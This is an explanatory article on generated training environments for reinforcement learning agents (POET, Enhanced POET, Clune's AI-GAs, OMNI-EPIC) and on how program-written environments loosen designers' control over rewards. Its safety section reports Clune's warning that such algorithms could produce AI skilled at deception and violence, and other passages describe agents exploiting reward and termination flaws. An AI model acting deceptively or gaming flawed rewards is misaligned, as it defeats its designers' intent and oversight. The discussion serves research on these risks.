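# Environments Written as Code and the Designer's Control over Generated Training Tasks

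## What an environment encoding is and what it fixes in advance

Automatic environment generation methods use an algorithm, rather than a person, to produce the simulated worlds where AI agents train. The form in which a system represents these worlds is its *environment encoding*, which determines in advance what the system can generate. The first systems could only adjust a few numbers that a designer had picked, such as the width of the gaps in an obstacle course. Newer ones ask a language model to write the world as program code, sometimes along with the goal and the reward. Researchers disagree about this change. Some hold that agents will never become very capable in worlds built from a short list of numbers. Others reply that the short list was also a safety measure, since nothing outside it could appear in training. A third group thinks code is acceptable as long as it runs inside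 a simulator that it cannot alter.

### Reinforcement learning and generated environments

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment and chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions using a policy, usually a neural network, which training adjusts to raise the total reward over an episode, with later rewards counting for a little less than earlier ones. To train a robot to walk, a designer therefore has to define a reward that increases when the robot walks.

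A policy trained in a single world often fails in a slightly different one, so designers vary the world during training. The simplest way, domain randomization, picks each variation at random. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) explains that this works poorly because blocks scattered at random over a grid hardly ever form a maze. Rewarding the generator (the algorithm that proposes new environments) for making the agent fail creates a different problem, because the surest way to defeat an agent in a maze is to wall off the goal.

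Their alternative, PAIRED, trains a second agent alongside the first and rewards the generator with the difference between the two agents' scores. The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze, which both agents fail, or for a trivial one, which both solve. It is rewarded for mazes that the second agent can solve and the first cannot yet, so it has to look for harder mazes as the first agent improves. The gap between the best achievable score and the agent's actual score is called regret. Later systems mostly estimate regret without a second agent, which takes less computation. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025), for instance, adds the agent's errors in predicting its own future score to a separate model's errors in predicting what will happen next in the environment.

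### The formal model

Dennis and colleagues called the general problem unsupervised environment design, and the field still uses their mathematics. It starts from a standard object, the partially observable Markov decision process, which describes one environment completely. They added a slot for whatever the designer leaves open and named the result an *underspecified* partially observable Markov decision process, or UPOMDP. It has eight parts:

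M = ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩

- **A** is the set of actions the agent can take. For a simulated two-legged walker, these are the motor commands to two hips and two knees.
- **O** is the set of observations the agent can receive. The walker gets 24 numbers, ten of them distance readings of the ground ahead and the rest facts about its own body.
- **Θ** is the set of free parameters. One setting, θ, might mean "gaps two units wide, stumps one unit high". The literature calls the environment that results from a setting a *level*.
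- **S** is the set of states, where a state holds everything true of the world at a moment, visible to the agent or not.
- **T: S × A × Θ → Δ(S)** is the transition function. It takes the current state, the agent's action and θ, and gives a probability distribution over next states.
- **I: S → O** is the observation function, which picks out what the agent sees of a state.
- **R: S → ℝ** is the reward function, which attaches a number to each state.
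- **γ** is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards count for less.

In the 2020 version, θ can change at every time step. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that outside forces push around as it moves. Later versions usually choose θ once per level.

Θ enters only the transition function T, not the reward function R. The generator can move walls or change friction, but the reward for reaching the far side stays as the designer wrote it. The designer therefore still sets the goal, while the generator determines how hard it is to reach and by what route.

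Recent work has kept this arrangement. Cho and colleagues write that all levels share the reward function and the discount factor, while θ sets the starting state and the transitions. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026), θ also enters the transition function, and all environments share one reward function. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines Θ more loosely, as "a set of environment instances", but still uses one reward function. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead defines the parameterized world without a reward and makes the goal a separate function, which a researcher can change while keeping the world the same.

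How firmly a shared reward function fixes the goal depends on what the state contains. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, the goal's position is a free parameter, so the generator decides where the goal square sits, but the designer still decides that reaching it is rewarded. Suppose instead that the state includes a number, c, and the reward function is R(s) = c. The transition function takes θ, so θ can determine when c goes up. The same reward function still formally applies to every θ, but in practice θ determines the reward. The walker's state has no such entry and its free parameters can't add one, so the designer does control what the walker is rewarded for. An environment written as unrestricted code can have such an entry, and the formal definition then doesn't stop the generator from determining the reward.

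Not every system fixes the reward or goal in advance. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, list reward functions among the things that configuration parameters control in environments like the game NetHack. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, observed that earlier work on environment design had only considered a fixed task, and built ATLAS, which generates the goal along with the world. ATLAS expresses a goal as a reward machine, a small diagram of states and transitions that gives a reward when the agent reaches the last state. One such machine represents "go to a ball, then go to a red square". The generator composes these goals freely, but its designers still decide what kinds of goal are possible, because they wrote its vocabulary of three relations (in front of, carrying, next to), four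 kinds of object and six colours.

### One obstacle course, four encodings

Take a course for the two-legged walker, seen from the side, with rough ground, some gaps and some stumps.

**Hand-picked parameters.** In POET, an early system that evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, a course is a short list of numbers from which a person can read its difficulty. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) uses five parameters: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and surface roughness. Heights and widths are intervals, and the simulator picks the size of each stump or gap at random from its interval, using a stored random seed so that it can recreate the same course later. For example, a course might have gaps (0.4, 1.6), stumps (0.2, 0.8), roughness 1.1, no stairs and seed 7. Each parameter has a maximum, such as 5.0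 for stump height and 10.0 for gap width and roughness.

The simulator fixes everything else about the course, and the generator cannot change it. The walker loses 100 points for falling. On any other step, it earns 130 times the distance it moves forward, minus small penalties for tilting its body and for motor effort. An episode ends when the walker falls, finishes the course or uses up 2,000 time steps. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

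A year later, *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a small pattern-generating neural network that takes a horizontal position x and returns the height of the ground there. Evaluating it at each x from left to right produces the landscape. An evolutionary algorithm adds nodes and connections to the network over time, so early courses tend to be flat or gently sloped and later ones can be very intricate.

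In this encoding, the example course is a set of nodes and connection weights, none of which directly sets the gap width. A gap is a place where the curve drops steeply and comes back up, so finding the width of the widest one requires drawing the terrain and measuring it. The designers limited the network's weights to between −10 and 10, but these limits have no simple relation to how tall a wall can get. Wang and colleagues claim that networks of this kind can in theory express any landscape at any resolution. These landscapes have only one height per position, so they can't include tunnels or overhangs, and the reward, the ending conditions and the 230-point threshold are the same as before.

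**Program code.** A program for the example course might read:

```python
def course(length, rng):
    height = rng.normal(0.0, 0.05, length)        # rough ground
    x = 20
    while x < length - 20:
        gap = rng.integers(4, 9)
        height[x : x + gap] = -5.0                # a gap
        height[x + gap + 6 : x + gap + 8] += 0.8  # a stump after it
        x += gap + 20
    return height
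```

The gap width can again be read from the code, as can the order of the obstacles. Replacing `0.8` with `0.8 * x / length` makes the stumps grow towards the finish. The list of parameters cannot represent this because it draws every stump from the same interval. *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies this plan in a real system, Eurekaverse, which trains a four-legged robot in parkour. A language model writes a Python function that returns a grid of ground heights and a list of eight goal points, and the robot trains on the result.

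How much generated code can determine about an environment depends on what the surrounding system accepts from it. Eurekaverse accepts terrain and goal points, and all the training runs that Liang and colleagues compared used the same reward. In OMNI-EPIC, the model writes whole environments, including the reward, while DiCode keeps generated code inside an existing game engine. All three systems use the same programming language but give the generated code quite different degrees of control, so we can infer little about control from the fact that a system uses code.

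The fourth encoding uses a **learned world model** instead of a simulator. A neural network, trained on records of what happens in some world, predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and those predictions are the environment. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune proposed using neural networks as environment generators to reach an encoding that could represent any possible learning environment, a property he named Darwin Complete. His demonstration at the time was limited to a network that generated training data for recognizing handwritten digits.

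In a world model, the example course might begin as a picture or a sentence describing stumps and gaps, but after that it exists only as a series of predictions made by a network. The encoding doesn't store the width of a gap, and nothing in it guarantees that a gap will be the same width when the walker returns to it. Whether the walker falls in depends on what the network learned about falling.

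By 2026 this was a recognized branch of the field. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey from May of that year, divides automatic environment construction into symbolic methods, which write rules in forms such as code, and neural methods, which store the environment in a network's weights. It sorts neural methods by whether they model the world as pixels, words or internal vectors. Li and colleagues credit symbolic environments with engineering reliability and neural ones with unlimited scale, and they list hybrids as a direction for future work. They also judge that the field has decent methods for checking an environment's correctness but much weaker ones for checking its fidelity to the real thing. This gap matters more for neural environments, because a learned world model has no rules to inspect and so most needs fidelity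 checks.

The table shows who decides each part of the task under the four encodings, with code split in two according to what the program may return.

| | Hand-picked parameters | Pattern-generating network | Code returning terrain only | Code writing the whole environment | Learned world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Generator, within listed ranges | Generator, any height curve | Generated program | Generated program | Network, from a prompt or starting state |
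| Dynamics | Designer's simulator | Designer's simulator | Designer's simulator | Generated program, on top of any simulator it calls | Network, as learned from data |
| Reward | Designer | Designer | Designer | Generated program | Network, or a function the designer attaches |
| Ending condition | Designer | Designer | Designer | Generated program | Network, or a rule the designer attaches |
| Success check | Designer (finish with 230 points) | Designer (finish with 230 points) | Designer counts goal points reached; program places them | Generated program or a separate judging model | A separate judge or rule |
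| Actions and observations | Designer | Designer | Designer | Designer, unless the program may redefine them | Whoever trains the network |

The first three columns are nearly identical below the top row. Moving from a list of numbers to a network, and then to a terrain program, greatly widens the range of landscapes, but the designer still controls the goal. The designer gives up much more control in moving from the first code column to the second.

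### What a generator could propose and what it does propose

The encoding fixes the *expressible set*, which is every task the system can represent, whether or not it ever comes up. The tasks the agent meets in training depend on the *proposal distribution*, the tasks the generator tends to produce from that set. In the formal model, Θ is the expressible set and the generator is a separate function, which Dennis and colleagues write as Λ: Π → Δ(Θᵀ). It takes the agent's current policy and returns a distribution over sequences of settings, where T is the number of time steps. Domain randomization, the adversary trained to make the agent fail, and PAIRED are three choices of Λ over the same Θ. A maze with a walled-off goal is in the expressible set in all three cases, but only the adversary has an incentive to keep building it.

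Changing the proposal distribution can change what the agent learns even when the set of expressible environments stays the same. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car on roads that occasionally ice over. Every training road is legitimate, but a generator that selects for useful challenges will propose far more icy ones than the car will ever meet. Because ice is hard to spot in advance, the car learns to assume it and then drives very slowly in fair weather.

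With a short list of parameters, what the encoding can express stays fairly close to what the generator is likely to propose, because a designer can survey the whole list and imagine the extremes. With code, the two can differ widely. Eurekaverse can express every height map that a Python function can compute, but its proposals start from one worked example in the prompt, and the language model initially has no information about what the robot can do. In later rounds the model also receives training statistics, such as success rates, and rewrites the environments that trained the best policy, so the distribution of proposals shifts as training goes on. A few hundred sensible terrains from the first round are therefore weak evidence about the fifth, and weaker still about what the encoding permits. Likewise, the fact that a Python program could describe a terrible environment is poor evidence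 that a model asked for parkour terrain will write one.

A designer can limit generated tasks in two ways, and POET used both. The maximum of 10.0 on gap width is a *bound by construction*: the encoding cannot represent a wider gap, so mutation can never produce one. POET also ran a *check after generation*. It tried an agent on each new course and kept the course only if the score fell between 50 and 300, which removed courses that were too hard or too easy for the current agents. The cap applies regardless of the generator or the agent, but the score filter depends on the agent being tested, so the same course can fail early in a run and pass later.

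Eurekaverse limits terrain height with a check after generation. The language model can write a wall of any height, and a validity test rejects terrains that exceed a maximum height or height difference. The system could easily have enforced this limit by construction instead, by clipping every height map to the permitted range before the robot sees it. Solvability is harder to guarantee by construction. In ATLAS, designers can restrict goals to objects present in the level, so no goal mentions a red door in a world without doors. Some of the resulting tasks are still impossible, for instance when the key exists but the agent cannot reach it. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues point out that guaranteeing solvability may require solving the problem while generating it.

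As the number of generated tasks grows, a check also lets more bad tasks through, while a bound by construction still lets none through, provided that the designer could state the bad property in terms the encoding controls. If a check misses one bad task in a hundred and the generator proposes ten bad tasks, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10%. If the generator proposes ten thousand, roughly a hundred will get through, and more if it learns what the check overlooks. Gap width is easy to bound by construction. For "rewards the agent for something the designer would not have wanted", this may not be possible in any of the encodings above, except by not letting the generator set the reward.

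## The case for widening the encoding

POET's cap on gap width keeps every wider gap out of training, including any that would have taught the walker something new. Wang and colleagues, who built POET, came to see such limits as a defect. They thought a system that invents its own tasks should keep inventing them for as long as it runs, which it can't do if a person has listed beforehand everything a task may contain. Once the generator has tried the noticeably different combinations, it has little left to propose. In 2020 they wrote that "innovation will eventually grind to a halt if the domain itself is limited". They wanted an encoding that could represent tasks its designer had never thought of.

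Researchers who favor a wider encoding take natural evolution as their model. Evolution produced both problems (leaves high up on a tree) and solutions (giraffes), and has kept going for billions of years without anybody planning the order. They call such a process open-ended. Nobody knows which sequence of tasks would lead from present learning algorithms to something as capable as a human, and a person who writes the sequence by hand will probably leave out steps that turn out to matter. In *AI-GAs*, Clune makes a related point about self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. Self-play gives a Go agent better and better opponents, but an agent that only plays Go won't learn to drive or write poetry.

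### How POET invents a course

POET keeps a list of pairs, each with one obstacle course and one neural network that controls the walker on it. A run starts with a single pair of flat ground and a network with random weights. POET then trains every walker on its own course, and periodically makes new courses out of old ones and tries walkers on other courses. It trains the walkers with evolution strategies, a method that adds random noise to a network's weights to make 512 slightly different copies, scores each copy on the course, and shifts the original towards the copies that did well.

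A mutation creates a new course by changing some of an old course's parameters. The table lists the five parameters, the value each takes when a mutation first switches it on, and the size of later changes, which can be increases or decreases.

| | Stump height | Gap width | Step height | Number of steps | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.0 to 0.8 | 0.0 to 0.4 | 1 | random, up to 0.6 |
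| Change per mutation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | random, up to 0.6 |
| Maximum | 5.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 9 | 10.0 |

At each round of reproduction, POET goes through these steps:

1. A course may have offspring once its own walker scores at least 200 on it, a little short of the 230 that counts as a solution.
2. POET picks eligible parents at random, copies them, changes some or all of the parameters in each copy and draws a new random seed, until it has 512 children. Each child starts out with a copy of its parent's walker.
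3. POET runs that walker on the child course and applies its 50-to-300 score filter.
4. It ranks the remaining children by novelty, meaning how far their parameters lie from those of courses it has already used.
5. Beginning with the most novel child, it tries every walker in the population on the course, both as it stands and after one step of training there, and assigns the best performer. Then it applies the score filter again, because a walker from elsewhere may turn out to manage the course too easily.
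6. Children that pass join the population, up to a fixed number per round. When the population is full, the oldest courses retire to an archive.

To measure novelty, POET treats each course as a list of numbers, e(E), and averages its distance from the five most similar courses in the population and the archive:

N(E) = (1/5) Σ ‖e(E) − e(Eⱼ)‖, summed over the five nearest courses Eⱼ

A near copy of an earlier course scores close to zero. A course with far wider gaps than any before it scores high. (In describing their experiments, Wang and colleagues also mention a different rule for choosing among surplus children, which favours the courses with the lowest scores.)

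POET transfers walkers between courses throughout the run, and transfers can go in both directions. In one run the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle forward without standing up, which was good enough there. At iteration 400 POET made a child course with small stumps and copied the walker to it, where it kept tripping until, over several hundred iterations, it learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175 POET copied this walker back to the flat course, where it developed a faster gait and eventually scored 349, against 309 for the shuffling walker after the same amount of training. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the flat course would have kept its shuffling walker without the stumps. They trained that walker for another 3,000 iterations with transfer turned off, and it barely changed.

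They also tested whether the invented courses mattered for learning. Fresh walkers trained directly on three of POET's hard courses reached best scores of 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, since standing still avoids the 100-point penalty for falling. A hand-built curriculum that gradually raised each parameter towards the target did better, but fell well short on the harder courses, even with the same amount of training. Without transfer, POET never solved a course that combined gaps of at least 6.0, stumps of at least 2.4 and roughness of at least 4.5.

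The comparison somewhat favours POET, because the targets were courses that POET had already solved. It shows that some skills are easier to learn by training on a range of invented tasks than by training directly on the target, but not that POET could reach a course someone else had picked. Wang and colleagues say that POET can't guarantee this.

The POET paper acknowledges that the system can eventually "max out" the difficulty because its encoding caps gap width and stump height. The walker's fixed body also limits how wide a gap it can jump. POET never changes the reward, but the paper calls a separate reward function for each environment a natural extension, so widening the encoding would eventually mean varying the goal as well as the landscape.

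### Measuring novelty without a list of features

Enhanced POET replaced the list of parameters with a network that draws the terrain, which breaks the novelty formula. Two lists of five parameters are easy to subtract, but two networks may have different numbers of connections. A small change to one weight can also reshape a whole landscape or barely affect it, so the distance between two networks' weights is a poor measure of how different their courses are.

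POET used the same hand-picked features to describe a course and to decide whether it was new. Such a system can detect novelty only along the dimensions its designer listed, even if it could build something else. Wang and colleagues therefore used the network to describe the course and the walkers' performance to decide whether it was new. A course that changes which walkers do well or badly probably poses a new kind of challenge.

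To compute this, Enhanced POET runs every current and archived walker on the course and limits very high and very low scores to a fixed range, since a walker that fails completely or succeeds easily isn't learning much. It then replaces the scores with ranks, spaced evenly from −0.5 for the worst to 0.5 for the best. The novelty formula stays the same, but now it compares lists of ranks. Here is an example with three walkers and invented scores:

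| | Walks with one leg raised | Shuffles | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground: score | 240 | 260 | 290 |
| Flat ground: rank | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stumps: score | 200 | 60 | 120 |
| Stumps: rank | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The raised leg wastes energy on flat ground but clears the stumps. The distance between the two courses is √(1² + 0.5² + 0.5²), or about 1.22. If all three walkers scored 20 points less on a third course than on flat ground, their ranks would be the same on both, so the distance between those two courses would be zero, however different they looked.

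This measure works for any environment that can score an agent, so it allows much wider encodings. However, on the original five-parameter courses, POET needed about 82% more computation with the new measure than with the old one to reach the same variety and difficulty. The designer also loses a form of supervision. The old novelty score showed which listed feature had changed, such as a wider gap, but the new one shows only that the walkers' ranking has changed.

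Enhanced POET lets a network generate the terrain. Each node in the network applies a basic function such as a sine, a square or a sigmoid. A network that computed 0.1x + sin(x) would produce a row of hills climbing to the right. If a mutation passed the sine through another node that squashes large values, the hilltops would flatten into plateaus, without anyone having to list plateaus as an option beforehand.

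### Counting inventions

To test whether a wider encoding keeps a system inventing new environments, researchers need a way to count them. Wang and colleagues proposed ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against every walker the run has produced so far, and if the system eventually solves it. The first condition excludes repeats of mastered challenges, and the second excludes impossible courses.

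Wang and colleagues ran the original POET and Enhanced POET five times each, normally for 60,000 iterations with 40 active courses, which took Enhanced POET about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The original's count kept pace at first but flattened out after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count kept rising almost in a straight line to the end, though slightly more slowly after 30,000 iterations. They attribute the slowdown to harder courses, on which a walker needs longer to reach the score that allows its course to have offspring. They attribute the original's plateau to its encoding, which offers a few types of regularly shaped obstacle and so runs out of new courses.

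This is the best evidence that invention stops when the encoding is exhausted, but the two versions differ in more than their encodings. Enhanced POET also has the new novelty measure and a stricter rule for transfers, which requires an incoming walker to beat the incumbent's five most recent scores. Wang and colleagues tested each of these changes on the old encoding, but they measured only how much computation each needed to match the original's results. They report no ANNECS curve for the new algorithm on the old encoding, which would isolate the effect of the encoding.

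The old encoding is exhausted when earlier walkers have already mastered every course that a later walker could learn to cross. Courses of other kinds never run out. Stump heights move in steps of 0.2 up to 5.0, which gives 26 possible values and about 350 possible intervals, and gap widths give the same number. Together they make over 120,000 combinations, and roughness varies continuously as well. The number of unmastered courses that a walker can still learn depends on the walkers as well as on the encoding.

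### Better terrain, same task

The courses that Enhanced POET generated are much more varied than the old ones, with long slopes, jagged ground and cliffs from which the walker must drop and land safely. But the task is always to reach the right-hand end without falling over. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that obstacle courses are finite and that the count would probably flatten eventually. They attributed this to the domain rather than the algorithm, and hoped for "a domain without bounds, or at least with bounds beyond our conception".

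More invention also didn't produce more general walkers. When the walkers from the first 80 courses of one run were tested on all 80, each mostly did well only on its own course, and none could solve all or most of them. This was partly by design, since POET pairs each walker with one course. A rising ANNECS count is therefore evidence of a growing collection of specialists. Producing a generally capable agent takes a further step, which the count doesn't measure.

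Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) studied the other possible limit, the walker, in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*. In Enhanced POET, every walker's network has two hidden layers of 40 units throughout the run. Nasir and colleagues kept Enhanced POET's terrain networks but let the walkers' networks grow as well, starting with no hidden units and adding units and connections over time. They compared this system, ATEP, with two versions of Enhanced POET, one with hidden layers of 40 units and one with layers of 20.

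The 20-unit walkers solved fewer than 80 courses in the whole run. The 40-unit version kept up with ATEP early on, but its count of solved courses began to grow more slowly after about 13,000 iterations, while the best version of ATEP continued at a steady rate. All of them drew courses from the same encoding, so the slowdown can't have come from the encoding running out of new courses. Nasir and colleagues concluded that a network of fixed size eventually becomes too small for the courses it meets, and that choosing a larger fixed size only delays this.

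The evidence that a shortage of units held the other systems back is mixed. The comparison with ATEP includes only two runs of each system, with 20 active courses instead of 40. ATEP also replaces the training method and tests far more candidate walkers, which makes a run take about three times as long. The best version of ATEP had the fewest units of any system for most of the run, which is odd if the others had too few. The comparison between 20 and 40 units is cleaner because the two versions differ only in network size. The larger one did much better. So network size matters at least for small networks, and something else about ATEP probably explains the rest of its advantage.

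The original encoding was still too narrow. POET and Enhanced POET used walkers of the same size, trained with the same method, so a lack of capacity can't explain why POET's ANNECS curve flattened so much earlier. But the walkers' limited capacity does weaken the idea that widening the encoding is enough. After a certain point, a wider encoding mostly adds courses that the walkers can't learn, and those don't count toward ANNECS.

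### Any possible learning environment

If obstacle courses are bound to run out, one response is to find a bigger domain. Clune had already gone further in *AI-GAs* (2019). He listed things POET's simulator could never produce, whatever numbers the generator chose: doors, tire swings, worlds to swim in, sound, smell, games of chess, and problems that require learning various kinds of mathematics. He called an encoding with no such omissions Darwin Complete. The name is modelled on "Turing complete", the term for a system that can carry out any computation, and refers to the environments that made Darwinian evolution successful, all of which the encoding would include. Clune counts the reward function as part of the environment, so a Darwin Complete encoding covers goals as well as worlds.

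He proposed neural networks as the generators. Recurrent networks, which feed their own output back in as input, are Turing complete, so they could in principle produce anything from a set of labelled pictures to a three-dimensional world with sound and touch. They could also generate opponents, which would make the networks more expressive than self-play. A general-purpose programming language is another candidate for a Darwin Complete encoding, and OMNI-EPIC uses one.

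Clune and his collaborators built a small version, which they called a Generative Teaching Network. It works in a loop:

1. The generator network produces training data.
2. A second network, the student, learns from that data.
3. The researchers test the student on a real task that they chose beforehand.
4. They calculate how each of the generator's weights affected the student's test result, by working backwards through the student's entire training, and adjust the weights to improve it.

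The real task was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The generator was free to produce images that looked nothing like digits, and it did. Clune describes them as unrecognizable and alien. Students trained on these images still learned to read real handwritten digits, four times faster than students trained on the real images.

The result shows that training data can be useful without making sense to a person, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to check generated tasks by looking at them. The researchers could still test the student because they knew exactly what they wanted it to do, but an open-ended system has no such target. The experiment also provides very little evidence about Darwin Completeness itself, because generating images for a digit classifier is very different from generating worlds for agents.

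The definition also has a weakness. It covers only what an encoding can express, and a recurrent network that can represent chess will not come up with chess by itself. Clune recognized this and warned that such networks might be so expressive that searching them would be intractable. He also called it an open question what an open-ended generator should be rewarded for. His most promising idea was to reward it for environments that agents trained elsewhere learn faster than beginners do, and in which those agents still have something to learn. The first condition is meant to exclude worlds that are merely strange, and the second to exclude worlds that teach nothing. POET's score filter is a crude version of the second condition.

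### What Clune says about safety

Later in the same essay, Clune argues that his approach to general AI, running an algorithm that generates it, is more dangerous than the usual one of assembling it by hand from parts that people understand. His approach combines automatic design of the network's architecture, automatic design of its learning algorithm, and automatic invention of environments. His warnings apply to the whole programme, so they don't directly compare wide and narrow encodings.

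One worry is that the approach could succeed suddenly. By definition, he writes, it tries to start a runaway process that ends in intelligence greater than ours. Researchers might combine the right ingredients without realizing it and see little sign of progress beforehand. He thinks this is unlikely to happen soon.

Another danger is that the resulting AI is less likely to share human values, because its makers have less control over how it develops. A researcher who copied the competitive conditions of life on Earth, for example, might get an AI that is good at violence and deception, because those traits help an agent win in that kind of world. The researcher might not intend this, since AI systems routinely find strategies that their designers didn't expect. And if ruthless competition were a faster way to develop the AI, or if people merely believed it was, some of them would have a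 reason to use it. POET's courses contain no other agents, so this danger only arises once the encoding can represent them and rules for competing with them.

He adds that the product would probably be a large black box, harder to understand than a system built piece by piece, though he concedes that this may make little difference because existing networks are already so opaque. He also says that the agents inside such a system might suffer.

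Clune gives three reasons for publishing anyway. He believes technology does more good than harm, though he allows that this one could be an exception. He thinks society is better off knowing about the approach and its risks. And if it is the fastest route to general AI, he expects somebody will take it regardless. The last reason is the weakest defence of his decision, since an essay urging more people to work on the approach can speed up its development.

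He recommends more safety research aimed specifically at AI-generating algorithms, and that the people who build them take part in it. He doesn't propose limiting what the encoding can express as a safety measure. Elsewhere in the essay he suggests that researchers might keep generated worlds inside a physics simulator, but mainly to make the search manageable and the skills relevant to the real world.

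## How a language model writes whole environments

Clune wanted an encoding that could represent any learning environment, but he warned that it might be too large to search. Five years later, he and three co-authors tried to solve both problems with language models. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write each environment as a Python program and to choose which environments are worth writing. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025.

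OMNI-EPIC's method for choosing tasks comes from an earlier system, *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023). A generator that selects tasks only because the agent can learn them will find countless tasks that aren't worth learning, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. Researchers had tried to define "interesting" with a formula, but generators that optimized the formula failed in strange ways. OMNI instead uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, on the theory that a model trained on so much human writing has learned what people find interesting. OMNI could only choose among tasks in a narrow domain, and OMNI-EPIC applies the same idea to tasks written as programs.

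### One turn of the loop

OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks, each with an English description and a program that implements it. The archive includes tasks that an agent failed to learn as well as those it learned. It starts with three seed tasks that the researchers supplied and has no size limit.

To propose a new task, the system picks one from the archive at random and retrieves up to five learned tasks and five failed tasks that resemble it. A separate model converts each task's text and code into a list of numbers, and tasks with similar lists count as similar. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, reads the retrieved tasks and describes one that should be new but not too hard for the robot to learn. Faldor and colleagues retrieve the most similar tasks rather than the most different ones so that new tasks can build on old ones.

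The same model then turns the description into Python, using five worked examples as a guide. If the program produces an error, the system sends the error message back to the model and asks for a corrected version, up to five times, before it drops the task. This step doesn't catch programs that run without errors but reward the wrong thing.

Next, a second model, GPT-4o, compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. If it isn't, the system discards it. According to the prompt, a task is interesting if it is novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, not too easy, or useful to people. Faldor and colleagues compare this step to a researcher who has an idea after reading a few papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new.

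An agent then trains on the task by controlling a simulated R2D2, the small wheeled robot from *Star Wars*, in the PyBullet physics simulator. Each task gets its own neural network, which starts as a copy of the network that learned the most similar earlier task. Training lasts two million time steps, or about an hour on two graphics processors.

Finally, a success check determines whether the robot completed the task. If it did, the system adds the task to the archive as learned. If it didn't, a model revises the environment, perhaps by changing the reward or simplifying the world, and the robot tries again. The published settings allow one revision, and if the robot still can't do the task, the system archives it as a failure.

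### A bridge with moving segments

In one run, the model proposed a bridge made of five coloured segments that move up and down. The robot learned to cross it. The model later combined this bridge with the gaps from a seed task, and the result makes a good example because Faldor and colleagues published its whole program. Two platforms stand 25 metres apart, and between them are six moving segments, each three metres long, with one-metre gaps. Simplified and with the names changed, the program does this:

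```python
def reset():
    t = 0
    put_robot_on(start_platform)

def step(action):
    old_distance = distance_to(far_platform)
    run_simulator(action)
    t = t + dt
    for i in range(6):
        segment[i].height = sin(pi * (t + i / 3))

def reward():
    on_bridge = 1 if robot.height > 0.25 else -1
    speed = (old_distance - distance_to(far_platform)) / dt
    return on_bridge + speed

def terminated():
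    return robot.height < 0

def success():
    return distance_to(far_platform) < 0.25
```

The reset function starts each attempt with the robot on the first platform and the clock at zero. The step function passes the robot's action to PyBullet, which calculates how the robot moves, and then sets each segment to its next height. A segment takes two seconds to travel a metre up, a metre down and back to the middle. Each segment is a third of a second ahead of the one before it, so a wave travels along the bridge.

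On every step, the reward gives the robot 1 point if it is above the surface of the platforms and takes away 1 point otherwise. It also adds points equal to the robot's speed towards the far platform, so a robot approaching at one metre per second earns as much for moving as for staying up. The termination function ends the episode when the robot's base, the part of its body that the program tracks, drops below the middle of the start platform. The success function tests the robot's horizontal distance from the centre of the far platform.

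The last two functions don't quite match the description, in which the robot succeeds when it reaches the end platform and the episode ends if it falls off. The success function requires the robot to be within 25 centimetres of the platform's centre. This is half the platform's thickness, probably a mistake for half its width, 1.5 metres, which the model used in several later tasks. A robot that crosses the whole bridge and stops a metre from the centre therefore fails the check, even though it has reached the platform.

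The termination function has a similar problem. A segment's surface, at its lowest point, is 0.75 metres below the height at which the episode ends. If the robot's base sits less than 0.75 metres above the surface, the episode can end as though the robot had fallen while it is standing safely on the bridge. The agent still learned the task, starting from the network that had learned the first bridge.

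### What the researchers no longer write

In POET, Wang and colleagues wrote the goal, the reward, the ending condition and the rule for when a course counts as solved. In OMNI-EPIC, a language model writes all four for each task. In the formal model of environment design, the generator chooses θ but cannot change the reward function R. In OMNI-EPIC, θ is a program that contains R, so every new environment has a new reward function.

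The goal is whatever the model describes. The published tasks include playing dodgeball, waiting tables in a busy restaurant and towing a person-sized box out of a two-storey building.

The prompt calls for a **reward** with several components that are easy to learn from, each between −10 and 10, but doesn't specify what they should measure. The model usually rewards the robot for staying upright or on the course and for getting closer to something, with a bonus at the end.

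The **ending condition** can change a task's difficulty as much as the layout can. In one run, the robot failed a course with ten randomly placed obstacles, where touching any obstacle ended the episode. Faldor and colleagues report that the system responded with an easier course that had fewer obstacles. The new program has nine, arranged in a grid, and according to its description, hitting one no longer ends the episode. That change probably helped more than the new layout did.

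The model also writes ending conditions that can never apply. In a task about jumping between moving platforms over water, the water is a solid blue slab half a metre below the tops of the platforms. The program ends the episode when the robot's base drops below the slab's surface, which can't happen to a robot standing on the slab. A robot that fell off a platform could drive across the water and jump only once, onto the last platform. Two later tasks, one of them over lava, have the same flaw.

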